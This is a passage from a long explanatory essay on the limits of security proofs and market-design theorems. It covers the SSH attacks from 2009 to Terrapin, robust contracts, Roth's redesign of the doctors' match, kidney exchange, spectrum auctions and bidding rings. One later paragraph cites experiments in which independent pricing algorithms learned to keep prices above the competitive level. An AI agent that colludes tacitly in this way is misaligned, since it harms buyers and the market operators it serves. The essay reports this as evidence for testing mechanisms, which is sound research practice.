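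$$\text{Adv}_{\text{SSH}} \;\le\; 2\,\text{Adv}_{\text{forge}} + 2\,\text{Adv}_{\text{cipher}} + 4\,\text{Adv}_{\text{tag}}.$$

The terms on the right are an attacker's chance of forging a tag, his ability to tell the block cipher from a random function, and his ability to tell the tag function from a random function. If all three are tiny, so is the left-hand side. This makes the defenders' claim exact, because anyone who wins inside the model must have beaten one of three named components.

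According to Paterson and Watson, the 2009 attack only "partially" invalidated the earlier analysis. Three other variants from 2002, including counter mode, resisted it. The three researchers who wrote the 2002 proof had already written a standard for using counter mode in SSH. When the attack became public, a British government advisory recommended switching to counter mode, so the repair came from the same research as the model that had failed.

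OpenSSH had meanwhile patched CBC without a new proof. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found that the patch still allowed a related attack, in which the attacker measures time instead of counting bytes. They also scanned the internet and found that, seven years after the fix, about 131,000 OpenSSH servers and 886,000 running Dropbear, a lightweight alternative, were still open to a form of the 2009 attack. These were about 6 per cent of all the servers they found. The paper also gives proofs for three newer encryption modes in OpenSSH, using a corrected and extended model of fragmented decryption.

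Seven years later, *Terrapin Attack* (2023) showed that these proofs relied on a false assumption about SSH's packet numbers. SSH starts counting packets during the unencrypted handshake and does not reset the count when encryption begins. The server signs only part of the handshake, so an attacker between the two parties can insert a harmless "ignore" message unnoticed. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) follows the counters through an example. The extra message moves the client's count from 2 to 3, and the last handshake message moves it to 4. The server, which never sent the extra message, numbers its first encrypted packet 3 and its second 4. If the attacker deletes the first packet, the second packet's number matches the one the client expects, and its tag is valid.

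Developers responded with a stricter handshake. As *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) explains, both sides now reset their counters to zero when the keys take effect and reject optional messages before that point. The same study found implementations that violate these rules. Miller (2025) has drafted the rules as an internet standard in *SSH Strict KEX extension*. *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Analysis of SSH* (2025) proves the security of a version of SSH designed to resist quantum computers. The proof covers the handshake and the encrypted traffic together and needs a weaker assumption about the key exchange than earlier proofs, but it leaves out low-level details of the software.

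None of these attacks solved a hard problem. The 2009 and 2023 attacks exploited behaviour that the schemes' proofs had left out, and the 2016 attack exploited a flaw in a patch that had no proof. Counter mode as Paterson and Watson analysed it has withstood all three. Terrapin fails against it because deleting a packet leaves the client's encryption counter behind the server's, so the next packet decrypts to nonsense and its tag is wrong. This supports the defenders, although each of the two omissions went unnoticed, at least in public, for seven years in one of the most closely studied protocols on the internet.

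### Proofs before release and proofs about code

Part of SSH's trouble was that its security proofs came late. Miller writes in *Terrapin attack and strict KEX* that he knows of none from before the protocol was standardised, so every flaw that later proofs missed was already running on millions of machines. TLS, which protects web connections, had a similar history up to version 1.2. For version 1.3, released in 2018, the standards body published drafts over about four years, and researchers analysed them as they came out. In 2016 Cas Cremers and three colleagues checked a draft with an automated prover and found a flaw in a proposed feature that let a server ask the client to identify itself late in a session. A malicious server could have used it to impersonate the client to another server. The working group changed the design before anyone depended on it.

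In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on the finished protocol that applies when two devices share a key in advance and either may open the connection. An attacker can send a device's own messages back to it, so that it connects to itself while believing it has reached its partner. The existing proofs had not allowed for one device both opening and accepting a connection with the same key.

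A protocol proof also says nothing about whether the programmers implemented the protocol correctly, which was the last of Lipton's four ways to fail. Verified cryptographic code narrows that gap. Programmers write the code together with a proof, which a computer checks, that it returns the specified result for every input. They can also prove that secret data never affects which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads, which removes the cause of Kocher's timing attack from the program. Firefox has shipped such code from a library called HACL* since 2017, and Google's Chrome uses verified arithmetic from an MIT project, Fiat Cryptography. (Researchers have verified auction programs with similar tools.)

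These proofs also rely on a model, in which a program's running time depends only on its instructions and memory addresses. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack showed that many processors change speed with their power consumption, which depends on the data they process. Code that followed the usual rules against timing leaks could therefore still reveal a key through its running time.

### Auctions in which the seller may cheat

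Economists can widen a model by adding moves to the game. The second-price theorem assumes that the auctioneer follows the rules. *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, makes the auctioneer a player who wants revenue. He talks to each bidder privately and may break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees is consistent with an honest auction against some possible set of rival bids. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from such deviations.

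The sealed-bid second-price auction fails because the auctioneer can add the invented bid of 99 described earlier. Ada knows only that she bid 100, won and owes 99, which is what would have happened if a real rival had bid 99. Ben, who bid 80, knows that he lost, as he would have without the invented bid. The auctioneer gains 19, and neither bidder can detect the invented bid.

In a first-price auction an invented rival cannot raise Ada's price, because she pays her own bid, but that auction is not strategy-proof.

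An ascending auction keeps truthful play optimal and removes most of the auctioneer's information. He could pretend that somebody is still bidding after Ben leaves at 80, but he doesn't know Ada's value and may drive her away. Suppose he thinks each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 120. His best reserve price is then 60, so the clock starts there. When Ben leaves, Ada's value is somewhere between 80 and 120. Stopping honestly earns 80 for certain. Continuing to 90 makes a sale three times out of four and earns 67.5 on average, so cheating lowers his expected revenue. Without the reserve, cheating could raise it. If the clock had started at zero and Ben had left at 30, the auctioneer could have pushed the price to 60, sold with probability two thirds and expected 40 instead of 30.

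Akbarpour and Li prove that this holds generally for auctions that maximise expected revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are independent draws from one known distribution whose shape meets a standard technical condition. Under their trilemma, such an auction can have at most two of three properties.

| Auction, with the best reserve | Sealed bids, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
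|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Cryptography gives a partial way round the trilemma. In the auction designed by Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg (2020), bidders first send their bids in a locked form that nobody can read or change, and the auctioneer passes every locked bid to all the bidders before anyone opens one. He must therefore choose his invented bids before he knows Ada's. He could prepare several and open only the most useful, but he forfeits a deposit for each one he leaves locked. For many distributions of values, though not all that the trilemma covers, the auction maximises revenue and is both strategy-proof and credible. It needs two rounds and the assumption that certain computational problems are hard to solve.

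Akbarpour and Li's model still leaves out some cheating. Its auctioneer cares only about revenue from this sale, so the theorem does not rule out Ben paying him to discard Ada's bid. Other economists have added collusion among bidders to the game form, with mixed success. The wider theorem also needs stronger assumptions than the old one. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is best whatever anyone believes about the other values, but the ascending auction's credibility depends on the auctioneer setting the right reserve price for the distribution of values. Paterson and Watson's proof is similarly limited, since it uses OpenSSH's length checks and applies only to software that behaves the same way.

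### A contract for an agent whose options are unknown

Akbarpour and Li still specify what the cheating auctioneer can do. Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) drops that requirement for a contract between a principal, Grace, and an agent, Hugo. Hugo takes an action that Grace cannot see, and she pays him according to the output it produces, which may be random. She knows he can produce 100 by working at a cost to himself of 25, but he may have any number of other actions she has never thought of. She judges a contract by the least it can earn her on average, whatever those other actions are.

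If Grace were confident that Hugo had no other useful action, she could pay him 26 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. He would keep 1 after his costs, and she would expect to keep 74. But if Hugo finds a gamble that costs him nothing and has a 4% chance of producing 100, and otherwise produces nothing, he would earn 1.04 on average from it. He would therefore choose the gamble, and Grace's expected profit would fall to about 3.

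Instead, let her pay him a fixed share α of whatever he produces. From the known action he earns

$$U = 100\alpha - 25.$$

If he does something else, with expected output *Y* and cost *c*, it must be at least as good for him, so α*Y* − *c* ≥ *U*. Costs are never negative, so α*Y* ≥ *U* and therefore *Y* ≥ *U*/α. Grace keeps the share 1 − α of the output, which gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,Y \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,U.$$

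With α = 1/2, Hugo's known payoff is 50 − 25 = 25, the fraction equals 1, and Grace is guaranteed at least 25 on average. She gets 50 if he works as she expects. The worst case is a free action with an expected output barely above 50, which pays Hugo slightly more than 25 and leaves her about the same amount. No other share guarantees her as much. A third would guarantee about 17, and two thirds about 21. Carroll's main theorem is that no contract of any other shape can guarantee more than the best linear one.

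Hugo cannot gain under this contract without producing output, and Grace owns a share of all output. She needs no list of his actions, and it doesn't matter how clever he is at finding new ones. The AI mechanism of Bergemann, Koh and Morris, by contrast, required every action to come from a known finite set.

### The edge that remains

Every widened model still leaves something out, as the history of SSH shows, and defenders such as Damgård acknowledge this. Their stronger reply is that models differ in how they leave things out. A model that only adds the latest attack to a list protects against that attack. Paterson and Watson's theorem covers every strategy an attacker could follow with ciphertext fragments and error messages, including strategies nobody has invented, provided the three components hold. Carroll's theorem covers every action that affects Grace only through true output.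 A more capable adversary gains nothing within those limits and has to find another channel.

Carroll's result covers unknown ways to slack, gamble, cut corners or work better, as long as the contract pays for real output, output is never worth less than zero, and Hugo's only income is his pay. Theft breaks the last condition. If Hugo works and then steals all 100 before anyone measures it, he clears 75 and Grace gets nothing. Tampering breaks the link between pay and real output. If he spends 5 to make the meter read 100 when he has produced nothing, he collects 50 and clears 45, while Grace loses 50. Honest work earns him only 25, so he has an incentive to steal or tamper, and the guarantee fails if he does either.

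The model can be widened again to cover faked and stolen output. If each fake unit costs Hugo at least *k* and each stolen unit brings an expected penalty of at least *f*, he has no reason to fake when *k* ≥ α, because faking a unit earns him α. Stealing a unit earns him 1 but loses him α in pay, so he has no reason to steal when *f* ≥ 1 − α. With equal shares, both *k* and *f* must be at least one half, and if they are, the guarantee of 25 holds again. If fooling the meter costs only 0.4 per unit, Grace has to cut Hugo's share to 0.4, which lowers her guarantee to 22.5 and raises the penalty she needs against theft to 0.6. The algebra shows how good the meter and the policing have to be, but whether they are that good depends on the particular meter and police force, and can change if Hugo finds a cheaper way to fool one of them.

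## The case that market design must go beyond theorems

How hard it is to fool Grace's meter is a practical question, and economists who build markets for real clients tend to think that most of their work is answering such questions. In their view, a theorem is the first draft of a design, and designers make it safe by testing it, running it under sensible operating rules and repairing it when something breaks.

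Alvin Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, compared market design to building suspension bridges. In the textbook model of a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams never bend. The model is elegant, but nobody could build from it alone, because a real bridge must also cope with wind, water and soft ground. Engineers can't work out many of these effects on paper, so they study them with physical models and computer simulations, and over time they have built longer and stronger bridges on the same basic theory. Roth thought economists should do likewise. Theorems describe what always happens in a simple market and counterexamples show what can happen in a complicated one, but a designer also needs to know how often problems will occur and how much damage they will do.

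### Matching doctors to hospitals

Roth's main example is the market in which American medical graduates find their first hospital jobs. By the 1940s, hospitals competed so hard for students that they hired them two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts until a fixed date. That stopped the early hiring, but students held on to offers while they waited for better ones, and the season ended in hasty and broken agreements. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program. Students rank the hospital programs that have interviewed them, the programs rank the students, and an algorithm assigns the jobs.

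The theory of such clearinghouses centres on stability. A matching is stable if nobody is matched with a partner they find unacceptable and no student and hospital would both prefer each other to what the match gave them. Such a pair could make their own arrangement outside the match. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists when each student wants one job. In their procedure, every student applies to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps its favourite applicants, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choices. This continues until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. If a student still prefers another hospital at the end, that hospital has already rejected her for applicants it likes better, so it would not agree to leave the match with her. Roth later proved that honest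 ranking is every student's best strategy when students apply to hospitals, but not when hospitals make the offers.

None of this shows that stability matters to real hospitals. Roth looked for evidence in Britain, where regions had tried different algorithms. The stable schemes in Edinburgh (from 1969) and Cardiff survived, while four of six unstable schemes collapsed. Newcastle's unstable scheme multiplied the ranks that a hospital and a student gave each other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A hospital and a student who ranked each other fourth scored 16. The hospital could instead get its fifteenth choice if that student had ranked it first, because that pair scored 15.

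Newcastle and Edinburgh differ in other ways too, so Roth and the economist John Kagel tested the two algorithms in a laboratory. In each group, six people played firms and six played workers, and each earned between 4 and 16 dollars for a match, depending on the partner. They could match early, which cost each of them one or two dollars, or wait for the final period. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, early matches were costing each group about 8 dollars a round. The experimenters then ran the final period through one of the algorithms for fifteen more rounds. Early matching declined with Edinburgh's algorithm but not with Newcastle's. Each group was small, but only the algorithm differed, and the result matched the field evidence.

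### When the theorem fails

Gale and Shapley's proof assumes that no student cares where another works. By the 1990s, about a thousand of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were members of couples who wanted jobs near each other. Since 1983 the clearinghouse has let couples rank pairs of jobs, and when they do, a stable matching may not exist.

Suppose Iris and Jack will accept only one arrangement, Iris at City Hospital and Jack at Lakeside. Kay is single and prefers City to Lakeside. Each hospital has one place. City prefers Iris to Kay, and Lakeside prefers Kay to Jack.

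- If the couple have both jobs, Kay is unemployed, and Lakeside would rather have her than Jack. She replaces him, and Iris leaves with him.
- City now has a vacancy, and Kay prefers City, so she moves there.
- Lakeside is now empty. City prefers Iris to Kay and Lakeside will take Jack, so the couple get both jobs and the cycle starts again.

In 1995 the clearinghouse hired Roth to design a new algorithm. Students suspected that the old one, in which hospitals mostly made the offers, favoured employers and rewarded applicants who gamed their lists. Roth and Peranson describe the new algorithm in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. Students apply to hospitals in the order they list them, as in Gale and Shapley's procedure. When one member of a couple loses a job, the other withdraws from theirs, and the algorithm offers the vacated job to applicants that hospital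 had earlier rejected. It repairs one instability after another in this way. In a case like Kay's the repairs would go on forever, so the algorithm also keeps a log to detect loops.

No theorem established how often the algorithm would fail to find a stable matching, so Roth and Peranson ran it on the preference lists submitted to the medical residency match in five past years. It found a stable matching every time. They also tried processing applicants in different orders, which makes no difference in Gale and Shapley's simple market. In most runs nothing changed, and in the worst case 12 of 22,937 applicants got a different result.

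Next they measured how many people could have gained by lying. Suppose the hospitals make the offers. City's first choice is Leo and Lakeside's is Kay, but Kay prefers City and Leo prefers Lakeside. Kay and Leo each get an offer from their second choice, and since neither has a better offer, the match ends. If Kay lists only City, she rejects Lakeside, which then makes an offer to Leo. He drops City for Lakeside, and City offers its job to Kay. She gains by shortening her list, but if City had filled its place with someone else, she would have had no job.

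Roth and Peranson cut every applicant's list just above the job that person had received and reran the match. They then restored the lists of applicants who had not gained and repeated the process until the number of gainers stopped falling. That final number is an upper limit on how many applicants could have profited.

| | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,071 | 20,916 | 22,353 | 22,937 | 24,749 |
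| Members of couples | 694 | 854 | 892 | 998 | 1,008 |
| Different result under the new algorithm | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Could gain by a shorter list, old algorithm (at most) | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Could gain by a shorter list, new algorithm (at most) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The theorems do not hold exactly in this market because it includes couples, but the departures are small. Without couples, every applicant whose match changed would have preferred the new algorithm's result. In this market, 65 of the 91 affected applicants did. Hospitals had slightly more opportunity than applicants to gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the new algorithm, up to 36 of 3,745 programs could have gained by shortening their lists in 1995, and a closer check lowered that limit to about 22.

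Applicants might have been gaming their lists for years, in which case the lists would not show what they could gain by doing so. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets with randomly generated preferences, so that they knew what each applicant actually preferred. When each applicant ranked every hospital, more than 90 per cent of applicants in a market of 1,000 got different jobs depending on which side made the offers. When each ranked only 15, in a market of more than 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand did. So the market is hard to game partly because nobody can attend hundreds of interviews. Roth warned that electronic applications and teleconferencing might change this. The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm for the 1998 match.

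Researchers still test changes to the match this way. *Early vs Single Match* (2024) simulated a proposed early round in obstetrics and gynaecology, using the lists from 2014 to 2021 and the same algorithm. The paper explains that an early round offering only some of the places is bound to leave some applicants and programs who would prefer each other to their assigned matches. But the simulation has to reuse lists written under the existing rules, and applicants might well write different ones for an early round.

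### Operating rules for kidney exchange

Mona needs a kidney, and her brother Nick would give her one, but his is incompatible. Omar also needs a kidney, and his sister Pia is a willing but incompatible donor. If Nick's kidney suits Omar and Pia's suits Mona, the two pairs can trade, and a computer can find the best set of such trades in a large pool. The program assumes that every donor will go through with the operation. But if Pia gives first, Nick can change his mind once Mona has her kidney, leaving Omar with no transplant and no donor to offer in another trade.

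Hospitals can't solve this with a contract, since a donor may refuse surgery at any time. European legal instruments protect this right, according to *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*. Instead, hospitals made it standard practice to perform all the operations at once, so that nobody could collect a kidney and then withdraw, as HealthDay's *Non Simultaneous Transplants Can Increase Kidney Donation* explains. This takes a lot of resources, since a trade between two pairs requires four simultaneous operations and a trade among five pairs requires ten.

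A donor who wants to help a stranger makes a looser rule possible, under which every patient receives a kidney before their relative donates one. This donor's kidney goes to Mona, Nick later gives his to Omar, and Pia later gives hers to the next patient. Nick can still back out, and has the same incentive to do so as before, but Omar would still have Pia as a donor and could join another exchange. Rees, Kopke and colleagues (2009), in *A Nonsimultaneous, Extended, Altruistic-Donor Chain*, report ten transplants started by one such donor in July 2007. Five were simultaneous. In the others, "bridge donors" gave their kidneys as much as five months after their own relatives had received one.

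Operators then found weaknesses in the new rule. A chain could in principle continue indefinitely, but *Transplant Chains Beyond Kidney Donation* (2021), the National Kidney Registry's account, reports that chains soon ran out of compatible pairs, bridge donors waited a long time, and chains broke. The registry switched to a hybrid form in 2009. Doctors have also let donors they trusted give out of order. *Asynchronous Out of Sequence Transcontinental Chain Kidney Transplantation* (2021) describes a man who donated a week before his own partner in the exchange received her kidney, and every transplant went ahead.

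Few donors in kidney exchanges back out. *Addressing Kidney Transplant Shortage*, a review of the prospects for exchange in Jordan, cites 6 refusals in 1,748 paired donations, or about one in 290. *Increasing transplantability in Brazil* cites a study of American exchanges from 2008 to 2016 in which chains seldom broke, and most breaks happened because a donor turned out to be medically unfit.

### Trials before the spectrum auctions

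In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to auction radio licences, and it held the first sale in July 1994. Theory gave less direct guidance here than in the doctors' match. Licences are often worth more together than apart, and the VCG mechanism, which handles this in theory, had the practical defects that Rothkopf later listed. The FCC instead adopted a proposal from economists advising two of the phone companies. It sold many licences at once in ascending auctions and closed none until bidding had stopped on all of them. Under an activity rule, anyone who bid on too few licences early lost the right to bid on many later, which kept bidders from waiting until the end.

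This still left bidders exposed. Suppose a firm values two licences at 100 each if it gets both, but at 50 if it gets only one. If it bids 80 on each and wins only one at that price, it loses 30. The FCC could let firms bid on packages, but that can hurt small bidders. Suppose a national firm bids 100 for the pair, and two regional firms each want a different licence and value it at 60. The regional firms should win, because together they value the pair at 120, but each would like the other to raise its bid, and both may hold back too long.

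Nobody could settle by theory which problem was worse, and no field data existed, so the FCC's contractors ran laboratory experiments. The firm Cybernomics had people bid under both sets of rules. As the advantage of owning licences together grew, the existing auction allocated them less efficiently, while the package auction remained efficient but took many more rounds. Other researchers studied how hard it is to compute the winners. The worst cases are intractable, but ordinary commercial software could solve typical ones. In its rules for a sale then planned for 2002, the FCC allowed package bids but limited each bidder to a dozen packages. Roth cautions that the experiments showed only that package bidding could help, because the experimenters had invented the values without knowing how much the real licences gained from being together.

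Laboratory work is more reliable when it isolates a rule that people already use. Around 2000, eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bids piled up just before the deadline on eBay but not on Amazon. The two sites also attracted different sellers and buyers, so Roth and two colleagues randomly assigned people in the laboratory to one rule or the other, for the same goods, and found the same difference.

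Esther Duflo, an economist known for field experiments on poverty, argues in *The Economist as Plumber* (2017) that designers should stay with a project after it opens. Her plumber installs the machine, watches it run and adjusts it, knowing that theory offers little help with the details. She observes that officials rarely have the time or inclination to attend to such details and tend to settle them by hunch. The FCC worked somewhat like her plumber, making many small changes over its first two dozen or so auctions. In 1997 it restricted bids to preset amounts after firms had used the last digits of their bids to send each other messages.

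### What testing on people leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary human behavior. Two unstable British schemes survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital. The economist Utku Ünver repeated the matching experiment with genetic algorithms in place of human subjects. These programs keep the strategies that earn most and vary them at random. Roth notes that the programs, given a wide range of strategies, might learn to exploit the unstable mechanisms more thoroughly than the people had. So a mechanism that volunteers fail to exploit in an afternoon may still be easy to exploit.

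The low rate of refusals among kidney donors also depends on human conscience, since someone who cared only about avoiding surgery would withdraw every time. The practitioners' better safeguards don't depend on conscience. Putting each patient's transplant before the relative's donation protects Omar even if Nick has no conscience. Roth and Peranson's limit on profitable lying is also stronger than an ordinary test, because it counts every applicant who could gain by lying if they knew everyone else's list. In 1993 there were 22 such applicants. Skill at predicting other people's lists might have helped one of them discover that they could gain, but given those lists, it could not have let anyone else gain. The limit covers only changes to one's own list, and it assumes that applicants go on having few interviews.

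Random tests are weaker evidence against an opponent who is looking for trouble. If a share *q* of possible situations makes a mechanism fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests will reveal this is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If one situation in 100,000 is bad, 10,000 random tests have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, so nine times out of ten the designer sees none. If situations arise by chance, the designer may not need to worry much. But an attacker who can find the bad situation and bring it about can cause the failure every time. This is the practical form of Goldreich's warning that the attacker acts after the designer has finished.

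Repair also depends on failures that people can notice and survive. The doctors' clearinghouse replaced its first algorithm after a brief trial because it gave participants bad incentives, and English regions that had chosen poor designs abandoned their schemes. A winning bidder's bankruptcy ties up only some licences. But California's electricity market, which Roth describes as an unworkable hybrid, nearly bankrupted the state's utilities when wholesale prices soared while the prices they could charge customers stayed regulated. Practitioners would reasonably say that economists had designed only parts of it. Even so, it shows the danger of learning from a live system, and repair is no longer possible if an attacker takes everything in one night.

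Designers could therefore test a mechanism on artificial bidders before opening it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that experiments on AI agents are cheap, can run at large scale, and can use stakes like those the agents will face in use. Zhu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with language models. They put the same models through a sealed-bid auction and then a clock auction, so that only the rules differed, as in Kagel and Roth's experiment with people. Simulations can also reveal outcomes that nobody programmed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

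A discovery of this kind is solid evidence that a mechanism can fail. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the mechanism is safe. Hadfield and Koh think there is too little evidence about how even current models behave, and warn that findings may not hold for later ones. They add that small differences between humans and AI agents can grow when many of them interact, and that few benchmarks measure such interaction. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the models could only name a bid or decide whether to stay in, so the experiment could not have uncovered a bribe or a forged identity. To look for unmodelled actions, a designer would have to give capable agents a working copy of the deployed system, with its real software and accounts, and reward them for breaking it. Unlike a formal model, the copy would contain flaws that nobody had listed, but it would still omit the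 clerk who takes bribes unless somebody thought to include him.

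## Can a design survive bidders who act together?

Bidders who agree not to compete with one another form a bidding ring. The theorem about second-price auctions holds whatever Ada's rivals do, but it covers only changes to her own bid, not what she and Ben could gain by changing their bids together. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) notes that auction theorists have mostly relied on enforcement outside the mechanism to deal with collusion. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, call collusion "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue".

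Bidders can act together by explicit agreement, talking, making promises and often paying one another. They can also coordinate tacitly, without promises, when each sees from the others' bids that restraint is profitable. The law treats the two very differently, and a design that stops one may do little against the other.

### Why a second-price auction suits a ring

In the earlier example, Ada values an item at 100, Ben at 80 and an outsider at 30. If Ben agrees to stay out of a second-price auction, Ada pays 30 instead of 80, and the two can share the 50 she saves.

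Ben cannot profit by breaking his promise, because to win he would have to beat Ada's bid of 100 and pay 100 for something worth 80 to him, just as he would without the ring. In a first-price auction, the ring gains only if Ada lowers her own bid, here to about 31. Ben can then secretly bid 32 and make 48, about twice his half share of the ring's gain. Ada can stop him only by bidding about 80, which leaves no gain to share.

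*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that bidding rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, and suggested that this may be why sellers so often choose the sealed format. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) objected that Robinson took the ring's membership as given and assumed that members tell one another their true values. A member might exaggerate his value to get a larger share, for instance. The paper's solution is for the ring to hold its own second-price auction.

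- Before the sale, a go-between pays each member a fixed sum, and each member hands him a sealed bid.
- He sends only the highest bidder to the sale, and she bids there what she bid to him.
- If she wins, she pays the seller the auction price. She also pays the go-between the amount by which the second-highest bid in the ring exceeds that price.

Ada therefore pays the seller 30 and the go-between 50. Her total is 80, as it would be without a ring, so the truthfulness theorem still applies and the ring can rely on her to report her value honestly. If the go-between expects to collect 50, he can pay Ada and Ben 25 each in advance and break even on average.

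A sealed second-price auction even lets a ring pick the wrong winner. Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, showed that collusion remains easy when the chosen member does not have the highest value. If the ring chooses Ben, he can bid 200, and Ada would have to pay 200 to take the item from him. (An outsider with a value of 150 would make this an expensive mistake.)

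Marshall and Marx proved a version of the contrast for rings that leave some bidders out and fix members' payments before the sale. If the ring can only recommend bids, it can end all competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one, where it must have several members submit bids close together. Investigators could look for such clusters. If the ring controls its members' bids, it can end their competition in either format, though members who bid through stand-ins reduce its profits in the first-price auction.

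People don't follow the theory closely. In a laboratory experiment, Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010) found that subjects were as likely to form a ring, and to betray it, in first-price auctions as in ascending ones. The format mattered only for rings that held together after an open agreement, and these paid less in the ascending auction. A first-price auction may therefore limit a ring's gains more reliably than it prevents the ring from forming.

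### The stamp dealers' ring

A ring of eleven wholesale dealers operated at stamp auctions, mostly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until 1997. The New York Attorney General later obtained about a year of the ring's records. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how the ring worked.

Before each sale, members of the ring sent sealed bids for the lots they wanted, by fax or by hand, to a taxi driver they employed. The highest bidder won the right to the lot, and his bid became the ring's maximum at the real auction. If the ring won, he compensated every member whose bid had exceeded the auction price. At Sotheby's in June 1997, the ring bought one lot for $6,750.

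| Ring member | Bid within the ring | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | nothing |

The ring divided the gap between the auction price and each higher bid in steps. The winner kept half of the 750 between 6,750 and 7,500, and B and G split the other half. The winner also kept half of the 500 between 7,500 and 8,000, and G took the rest.

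Under this rule a losing member earned more by bidding higher. If B had bid 7,900, he would have received 287.50. Members therefore bid more than they thought the lots were worth. The winning bid became the ring's limit, so the ring sometimes outbid dealers who placed a higher value on the lot.

Asker used a statistical model to infer the members' true values and then calculated what each lot would have fetched with competitive bidding. On the lots the ring won, sellers lost 27 to 37 dollars on average, or 3 to 4 per cent of the price. Treating the ring's internal bids as true values would have put the loss at 74 dollars. Sellers received less than the competitive price on 27 per cent of these lots, by an average of 17 per cent. The ring's overbidding raised the price on as many as 19 per cent of the lots it won. Outside bidders probably lost at least as much as the sellers, because they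 either paid inflated prices or missed lots they should have won.

These estimates come from lots on which exactly two members bid. If the same pattern held for the rest, sellers lost between $207,000 and $269,000 on lots that sold to the ring for $6.4 million. Other rings have taken far more relative to the prices they paid. Asker recounts the 1919 sale of the library at Ruxley Lodge in England, where 81 booksellers together paid £3,161 for the books and then bid a further £10,292 for them among themselves. Such rings were legal in Britain until 1927.

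The theory of ascending auctions predicts that members of a ring won't bid against it. The stamp records contain no sign that any member did, although members may have cheated without being caught. The ring ended only when a dealer outside it went to the authorities.

### Losing bidders who win together

A ring at a second-price auction gains only if it includes the bidder who would have won. Under VCG, a ring made up entirely of losing bidders can also gain. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example with two radio licences. Quinn will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair and nothing for one licence. Rosa and Sam each want one licence and value it at 0.5 billion. If all three bid truthfully, Quinn wins and pays 1 billion, the combined value of the licences to Rosa and Sam.

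Now suppose Rosa and Sam each bid 2 billion. Their total of 4 billion beats Quinn's 2 billion, so each wins a licence. Without Rosa, the most the others could get is 2 billion, from either Quinn or Sam. With Rosa present, Sam's bid still counts for 2 billion. Her presence appears to cost the others nothing, so she pays

$$2 - 2 = 0.$$

Sam also pays nothing. The seller loses 1 billion, and the licences go to people who value them at half what Quinn would have paid.

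The theorem still holds because neither could gain by overbidding alone. If Rosa bids 2 billion while Sam bids his true value of 0.5 billion, both still win, but Rosa pays 1.5 billion for a licence worth 0.5 billion. Sam pays nothing, the same as if he had kept his word. Each can therefore break the promise without losing money and leave the other with a loss of a billion dollars, so two firms would need a good deal of trust to attempt this.

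A single firm can do this without a partner by bidding under two names. In the earlier licence sale, a firm in place of Rosa and Sam could make both bids itself and get both licences free. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara, who first studied such false-name bids, proved in 2004 that no auction for packages of items can always be efficient while keeping honest bidding under a single name optimal. Sellers also use false names. *Shill-Proof Auctions* cites a study that classed nearly 10 per cent of bidders on eBay Motors as shills, who bid on a seller's behalf to push up the price.

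Ausubel and Milgrom show that VCG is safe from both losing bidders who act together and bidders who use false names if, and only if, the items are substitutes for every bidder. The result assumes that bidders' possible values include all those in which a package is worth the sum of its parts. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes the bidder want less of another. The licences are not substitutes for Quinn, because if one becomes too expensive the other is useless to her. They would be substitutes if she would pay 1 billion for either licence and 2 billion for both. If Rosa and Sam then bid 2 billion each, each would pay 1 billion, twice what a licence is worth to them.

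This condition fails where package auctions would be most useful, since sellers accept package bids mainly when items are worth more together. It also doesn't stop a ring that includes a winner. With a single item, for example, the condition always holds, but Ada and Ben can still collude.

False names are easier to control than agreements between bidders. A regulator selling spectrum can check who owns each applicant, but a website that accepts anyone with an email address cannot. The website may do better to sell the licences as one lot in a second-price auction, where bidding under a second name can raise a bidder's price but never lower it. That would be inefficient in the earlier licence sale, because Cara would win the lot even though Dan and Eve together valued the two licences more.

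### Bids as messages

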